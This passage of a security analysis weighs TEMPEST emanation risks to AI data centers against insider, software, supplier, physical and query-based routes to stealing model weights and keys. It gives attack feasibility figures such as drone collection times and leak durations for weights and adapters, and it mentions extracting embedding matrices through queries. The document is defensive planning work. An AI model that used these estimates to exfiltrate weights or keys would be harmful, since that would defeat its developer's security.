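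**The remote campus** has 500 m of land around it, five times what the Air Force manual requires for its most lenient category, so the American rules would accept ordinary servers there. The German rules would require tested devices for secret data, because their zoning formula treats 500 m and a 5 dB wall as equivalent to about 890 m of open space, which is still in Zone 2. The land counts as inspectable space because the owner can search it and remove intruders. The *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a form from the US intelligence director's office (ODNI), similarly groups a company campus that has round-the-clock guards with military bases, and has entries for the distance to the boundary in each direction.

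A developer at this site would do better to spend money on vetting staff and inspecting deliveries than on shielding the hall. Thousands of people may work on construction, and any of them could hide a device in a wall before guards start controlling access.

**The shared building** fails the review. Its inspectable space is far below 20 m, and NSTISSC says a facility that shares a wall with uncontrolled space may need extra precautions. Sharing a building also undermines the Joint Security Commission's case for relaxing countermeasures, because a spy who rents the next suite has a legitimate reason to be there and can listen for months from a few metres away. The developer would need a shielded enclosure with filters on every line, or a different building. Moving only the key-handling equipment would be cheaper but would leave the servers' working keys exposed.

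**The foreign campus** has the widest margin on a map. But under the Air Force manual, land at US bases abroad is inspectable only if American personnel can get in with no more than an hour's notice. If the host country's police or military can close part of the campus for a day, the inspectable space could shrink to the hall itself. The host may also control the customs service, the utility and the inspectors who approve the building, much as the Soviet Union did around the American embassy in Moscow. Shielding the hall makes sense if the host is a plausible thief, but the construction and every delivery would also need close supervision.

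### More land or more metal

The table is for a hypothetical square hall, 100 m on each side, with a fence 100 m from its walls. It uses the 20 dB rule to show how far out the fence would have to move to weaken the signals further, and what the extra land would cost at an assumed $25,000 per hectare (about $10,000 an acre).

| Extra attenuation | Distance to the fence | Land inside the fence | Cost of the extra land |
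| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 m | 9 hectares | |
| 10 dB | 316 m | 54 hectares | $1.1 million |
| 20 dB | 1,000 m | 441 hectares | $11 million |
| 40 dB | 10 km | 40,400 hectares | $1 billion |

Land is cheaper than shielding up to about 20 dB, especially if the developer needs the space for power plants anyway. The light shield estimated earlier would cost about $47 million and block 50 to 60 dB. To get 50 dB from distance alone, the fence would have to be more than 30 km away. Where land costs $1 million per hectare, even the first 20 dB would cost over $400 million.

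Reducing the signal by 20 dB still helps against a slow attack. Weakening it that much, by moving the receiver from 100 m to 1,000 m away, would lengthen the radio attack on a gaming card from nearly eight months to more than 60 years.

Distance does much less against other threats:

- **Conducted signals.** A signal on a power cable or a pipe doesn't spread out as it travels, so the 20 dB rule doesn't apply. The Air Force manual tells reviewers to check whether pipes and ducts stay inside the inspectable space.
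- **Implants.** If a server accidentally emits a billionth of a watt and an implant transmits a tenth of a watt, the implant's signal is 80 dB stronger. It can be received 10,000 times as far away.
- **Co-tenants.** A developer that rents out one hall on its campus puts strangers inside its own fence.
- **Drones.** A drone 50 m above the roof is 26 dB better placed than a receiver 1,000 m away.

The official definition of inspectable space is three-dimensional, so it includes the air above the building. But a private landowner in the United States is generally not allowed to jam or shoot down a drone, so he probably does not control that air in the sense the definition requires.

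Flight time limits what a drone can collect. The attack on the gaming card, scaled up from the one-metre experiment, would need about 5 billion traces from 50 m. At a thousand traces a second, a drone would record 1.8 million in a half-hour flight. If the drone instead left a receiver on the roof, 10 m above the racks, the attack would need only 200 million traces. Recording them would take a little over two days if the roof didn't weaken the signal. Guards should therefore inspect the roof as well as the fence.

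### Abu Dhabi and US federal land

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build on about 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). If the campus were square, a hall at its centre would be about 2.5 km from the edge, enough for the most lenient zone in both the American and German systems. The safeguards announced at the time dealt mainly with preventing the diversion of American chips, which helps against hardware theft, and with having American companies operate the data centers, which would make it harder to tamper with servers. They don't establish who may search the land between the halls or who supervises the builders. A CTTA would need to know both before counting the 2.5 km as protection.

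In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department promoted them mainly for their existing energy infrastructure and potentially faster permits. The sites also have advantages in a TEMPEST review. Idaho's covers about 890 square miles, and the federal government has clear authority to remove an eavesdropper from its own land.

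Building on federal land doesn't make the tenant's servers or staff trustworthy. If several companies lease plots on the same site, each also needs to know how close its neighbors will build and whether its own guards may search the ground in between.

### What can wait

A developer has to settle some matters before construction, because it is hard to move a hall that stands too close to the road or to put metal under a floor that already holds racks. The builder also needs to know where pipes and cables will cross the walls, whether the main transformer will stand inside the fence, and how much room to leave for filters. Before committing money, the developer should negotiate the right to search the surrounding land into any lease or agreement with a foreign government, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

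NSTISSC tells agencies to consult a CTTA during initial planning and to commit no funds without the CTTA's agreement. According to SAME (2024), a society of military engineers, users may set up classified servers only after the room is accredited, and the accrediting official often sends the plans to a CTTA first. A late objection can therefore leave a finished room without computers. Fixing the room may mean removing a layer of plasterboard to put foil behind it, according to Adamo.

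Other measures can wait until the threat is clearer. An operator can add guards and drone detectors, replace copper data lines with fibre, buy low-emission workstations for the people who handle keys, or enclose one pod at a time. If the developer leaves a metre of clear space inside the outer walls and runs every service through a few planned openings, it can add the walls and ceiling of a shield later without moving the pipes. The shield's floor is harder to add later. At MIRI's prices, thin steel sheet for a 10,000 square metre floor would cost roughly $50,000 before labour, so it may be worth laying and joining the sheet under the slab even if the developer never finishes the shield.

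The operator should also repeat the review when the surroundings change. The Air Force manual requires a new review whenever the inspectable space grows or shrinks, which would happen if the developer sold part of its land or let another company build inside the fence.

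## How much protection do model weights warrant against this route?

Shielding a whole GPU hall does little to protect model weights as long as a thief can bribe an employee or exploit a software flaw. It makes more sense to protect the small amount of equipment that handles encryption keys, and to settle the few design choices that are expensive to change later before the hall is filled with racks.

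RAND's 2024 report was the first full public account of how an attacker might steal a frontier model's weights. It lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to the weights, and counts side channels, including emanations, as one of them. A thief could use a side channel to steal a key, then decrypt the weights or log in as someone who has access to them. RAND notes that many people consider it infeasible to leak all the weights through a side channel, because the weights are so large and the channels so slow.

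### Measures at each security level

RAND's first three levels include nothing aimed specifically at emanations. At SL3, guards check for intruders about once an hour and staff search for unauthorized devices about once a month, which might turn up a hidden receiver. The next two levels go further:

- **SL4:** Machines that store or use the weights don't share a room with untrusted devices, aren't visible through a window and don't stand near a thin wall with an untrusted neighbour behind it. Nobody brings a phone or laptop near them. The operator removes their cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts.
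- **SL5:** The weights get protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented intelligence. Staff inspect devices about once a week for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Calculations take the same time whatever the weights are, and outside connections add random noise and delays.

The SL4 measures cost little for a developer that controls its own building. But RAND concludes that they rule out any cloud service that doesn't give the developer at least a separate room.

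RAND's SL5 doesn't say how many decibels of radio attenuation a room needs. The noise and delays it calls for apply to network connections, where they hide timing rather than radio emissions. For the building, RAND cites the government's specifications for classified intelligence rooms and advises developers to consult the relevant agencies for the rest. Those specifications leave decisions about radio shielding to a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, so a private developer could follow them and still build an unshielded room.

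RAND's limits on network traffic give a better idea of how much leakage is tolerable. At SL4, RAND suggests hardware that limits a site's total output to about 5% of the size of the weights per year, which for a terabyte of weights is about 13 kilobits per second. A radio leak much slower than this would add little to the risk of weight theft, because the operator already lets more than that out over its cables, but keys would need a far stricter limit.

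### What the experts thought likely

RAND asked its experts to estimate how likely a single operation using each attack vector was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. Success only meant getting closer to the weights. The experts gave bribery or extortion a 60 to 80% chance of success when used by the most capable criminal groups or in standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. For top-priority state operations, they put the chance above 80% for bribery or extortion and for getting a trained agent hired.

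The experts gave especially varied answers about side channels. They also disagreed more about what states can do than about what criminals can do, and states are the most likely to exploit emanations. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer therefore lacks both a reliable record of cases and an agreed estimate of the risk.

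### Other ways to steal a model

The table compares emanations with five other routes. The entries for detection and for the defender's costs are mostly judgments.

| Route | Access the thief needs | What he gets | Chance of detection | Cost to the thief | Cost to the defender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emanations | A receiver nearby or on an outgoing line | Keys, designs and activity; so far only hints of large models' weights | Very low if he only listens | Cheap equipment, scarce expertise | Tens of millions of dollars for a hall, far less for one room |
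| Insider | One person with permission | Whatever that person can copy | Moderate | A bribe, a threat or a convincing story | Fewer people with access, slower research |
| Software flaws | A network connection | All the weights, if nothing limits output | Low at first, higher as data leaves | $10,000 to $2.5 million for an unknown flaw | A large permanent security team |
| Compromised supplier | Control of an update or a delivery | The same as for software flaws | Low | High, but shared among many victims | Vetting and inspecting suppliers |
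| Physical theft | Entry to the building | Servers and drives, possibly encrypted | High | Low for burglary, very high for armed force | Guards, locks and encryption |
| Queries to the model | A customer account | An imitation, or a small part of the weights | Moderate, since he needs many queries | Usage fees | Monitoring and limits on use |

**Insiders** can give a thief all the weights at once. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues that no head of a frontier lab has 50 employees who are each at least 98% certain not to steal the weights. Even if 50 such people had full access, the chance of a leak would be almost two thirds, because 0.98⁵⁰ is about 0.36. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows only 20 people to copy the weights, which by the same arithmetic still leaves a one-in-three chance. The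 calculation is more useful as a warning than as a forecast, because it assumes that employees act independently and that 2% doubt about someone means a 2% chance of theft.

A thief can also reduce the risk of recruiting an insider because, as RAND points out, a recruiter can pretend to work for anyone. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down, and then be unable to tell investigators who was really behind the request. Still, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of the cases in one US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data.

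**Software flaws** that the vendor doesn't know about are available to anyone with enough money. According to RAND, half of them stay hidden from outsiders for at least five years after an attacker finds them. AI software may have more of these flaws than most software. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that GPU firmware usually isn't audited and that common training software depends on many other programs.

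A compromised supplier can give attackers access to many organizations at once. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group that investigators linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid a back door in updates that 18,000 organizations downloaded. The attackers chose more than 200 of them for further spying and went undetected for about 14 months. The supplier doesn't have to sell computers. Thieves stole the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting in through its heating and air-conditioning contractor, and a GPU hall depends on its cooling equipment far more than a store does.

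**Physical theft** is crude, but it happens. RAND describes a data facility in Chicago where burglars incapacitated a guard and stole servers, the fourth break-in there in two years. If the drives are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, thieves can sell the hardware but can't recover the model from it.

**Querying** a model requires the least access. Researchers have recovered the embedding matrices of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer accounts. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible it would be to extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. In distillation, a thief instead trains another model on the original's outputs, which produces an imitation without the original weights.

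RAND also cites press reports of two leaked models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, and such copies are much easier to leak than weights kept in a guarded data center.

For a thief, the only advantage of emanations over these routes is that collecting them is harder to detect. Nobody has shown that a large model's weights can be recovered from emanations, whereas an insider could copy a file. The gap is smaller for stealing a decryption key. RAND cites an experiment that extracted keys from outside the room with $3,000 of equipment, but the target was a single computer, and it would be harder to isolate the signal of one server in a hall full of them.

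### Closing the easier routes first

Thieves usually prefer the easiest route that works, which is a good reason to protect against emanations last. Suppose a thief has a 60% chance of succeeding through insiders and, independently, a 5% chance through emanations. The thief's overall chance is 62%. Perfect shielding would reduce it to 60%, while halving the chance of success through insiders would reduce it to about 34%.

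RAND also recommends getting the controls at one level working well before spending on the next. One of its experts said that classified networks, which are meant to be isolated from the internet, have about 300 unintended communications a year. If governments struggle to isolate these networks, most AI developers probably have more urgent security problems than radio emissions.

The argument gets weaker as other defences improve. If the developer reduced all the other risks to a combined 2%, shielding against the 5% risk from emanations would cut the total from about 7% to 2%. No developer is likely to close every other route completely, so one that waited for that before adding shielding might never add it.

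A thief may also need to combine routes, such as copying an encrypted file through a software flaw and then finding another way to get the key. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. This would defeat many software attacks, but the chip still has to hold the key, and RAND said in 2024 that the versions available for GPUs did not protect against physical attacks. Stronger digital security could therefore make emanations more attractive to a thief.

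The cheapest route also depends on who is stealing the weights. RAND observes that once a state has developed a capability, it can reuse it at low cost. An agency that already has receivers and trained operators might prefer to listen from a rented room rather than approach an employee who could report the attempt.

### Planning the building now

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to start early because buildings take years to plan and construct. That is a good reason even if emanations aren't the biggest threat. RAND makes a similar exception to its own advice for developers that have to move up several security levels within a few years, recommending that they start on the slowest measures while they continue work on the lower levels.

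In a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise advise organizations that might eventually need the highest levels of protection to plan now for physical infrastructure, even if they don't finish it for years.

By the earlier estimates, a light shield costs about $47 million in a new hall. Adding one to a working hall costs at least that much, plus over $200 million in lost use of the racks if the work takes three months. If the only options are to build the shield at the start or add it later if needed, building it at the start is cheaper on average when the chance of needing it is above roughly 19%. For the full $105 million shield, the threshold is roughly 34%.

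Nobody outside government can estimate that chance well, but a developer has cheaper options than building a shield now, such as leaving room for one or moving its sensitive work to the next building. With these options available, there is a strong case for planning now but a much weaker one for building the shield.

Money spent on shielding also can't be spent on security staff. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 people. If each costs $400,000 a year, the team costs $40 million a year, so a light shield costs about as much as employing the team for 14 months. A developer that has neither should hire the team first, because the team would work on all the routes in the table.

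### Relying on cheap partial measures

Cheap measures can provide much of the protection that weights need, because the radio attack is already slow. A wider boundary can weaken the signal by 20 dB, which stretches the attack from months to decades. Another 20 dB has little practical value, since the model will be obsolete long before the attack could finish. RAND's SL4 rules on windows, walls and phones cost even less than extra distance.

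The same hundredfold delay would do little to protect keys. A spy who could otherwise recover a key in an hour would need about four days, and someone who has rented the suite next door can easily wait that long. A partial shield also wouldn't do much against an implant's stronger signal.

The devices that hold master keys can fit in a single cabinet, so a developer can afford to protect them fully. Partial protection therefore works best when it shields a few machines well, because thin shielding around thousands of machines would cost more and leave the keys exposed.

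### What would change the ranking

RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would settle for weights rounded to 4 bits each, because models still work fairly well that way. Many large models also consist of separate "experts", only some of which process each word, and RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. Together, these two reductions would cut the time needed to leak a trillion-parameter model at 5 kilobits per second from 50 years to about six. At the same rate, an entire 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights would take 74 days.

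Those times apply to a hidden transmitter. Compression helps a thief less when the thief has only accidental emissions to work from, because the difficulty of that attack seemed to depend mainly on the model's number of layers.

**Fine-tuned adapters.** An adapter, a small set of extra weights that fine-tunes a model, would take much less time to leak than a full model. At the same rate, a transmitter could send an adapter with ten million 16-bit weights in about nine hours. Where the underlying model is public, the adapter is the only secret, and it would deserve nearly as much protection as a cryptographic key.

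Better attacks would be a reason to give model weights higher priority for protection against this route. Examples would be recovering a realistic large model through a server case, or a cryptographic key from a working server across a fence. Intelligence agencies may be years ahead of the public literature. RAND gives the example of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers that academics made public in the late 1980s. IBM had discovered it by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it.

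Attacks that read screens or recognize model designs from radio signals already rely heavily on neural networks. These networks could let an agency search far more recordings with fewer experts. But their ability to fill in missing data helps much less with keys and weights than with text, so AI will probably improve attacks on screens and designs first. No analysis can recover information that noise has completely obscured.

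Some information may be worth more than the weights and still be small enough to leak quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. They report that the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who was two years behind and stole all the missing insights could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power. The rival could also use those insights in later models.

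Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that insights can leak through conversations and visible screens, and they list shielding against emanations among the measures for their two highest levels. Such leaks strengthen the case for protecting offices and meeting rooms much more than the case for protecting the GPU hall, because a technique that an engineer can explain in ten minutes is hard to work out from the radio noise of thousands of chips.

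But insights are also easier to steal in every other way. Participants in the 2026 study rated threats from people and careless processes as highly feasible for attackers at every level, including amateurs. In the 2024 study of weights, experts gave amateurs at most a 20% chance of success with bribery. An employee can give away an insight by accident in a conference talk, which is almost impossible with a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalization their central principle, so that fewer people know the whole of any important technique. Compartmentalization should come before any shielding, as it should for a model's design.

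They also point out that an organization may reasonably choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. The same reasoning applies within a data center, where a single standard for every room would either leave the keys exposed or require spending far too much on protecting the GPUs.

### Matching measures to assets

The table gives a proportionate starting point for a developer that builds on its own land in its own country. A shared building or an untrustworthy host government would justify more shielding.

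| Asset | Most plausible emanation route | Proportionate measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights of a large model | Hidden software or hardware that transmits them | Inspect deliveries, limit network output and keep a wide boundary; leave room to add a shield later |
| Secret adapter or small model | The same kind of transmitter, for hours or weeks | Run it in one shielded pod |
| Master encryption keys | Radio or power-line signals from the device that uses them | A tamper-resistant device in a small, fully shielded room with filtered power |
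| Working keys in the servers | Signals from a server while a model loads | Use encryption software that resists side channels, and load secret models through a few shielded servers |
| Algorithmic insights | Screens and conversations in offices | Limit who knows each technique; discuss it in soundproof rooms without windows or phones |
| Staff passwords | The sound of typing, or radio waves from a display cable | Require a hardware security key as well as a password, and ban phones near the keyboards |
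| Model design | The rhythm of a GPU's radio emissions from a few metres away | Keep strangers out of the hall and the rooms next to it |
| Timing and size of training runs | The site's power draw | Smooth the load as far as the grid requires, and accept that the utility will know the rest |
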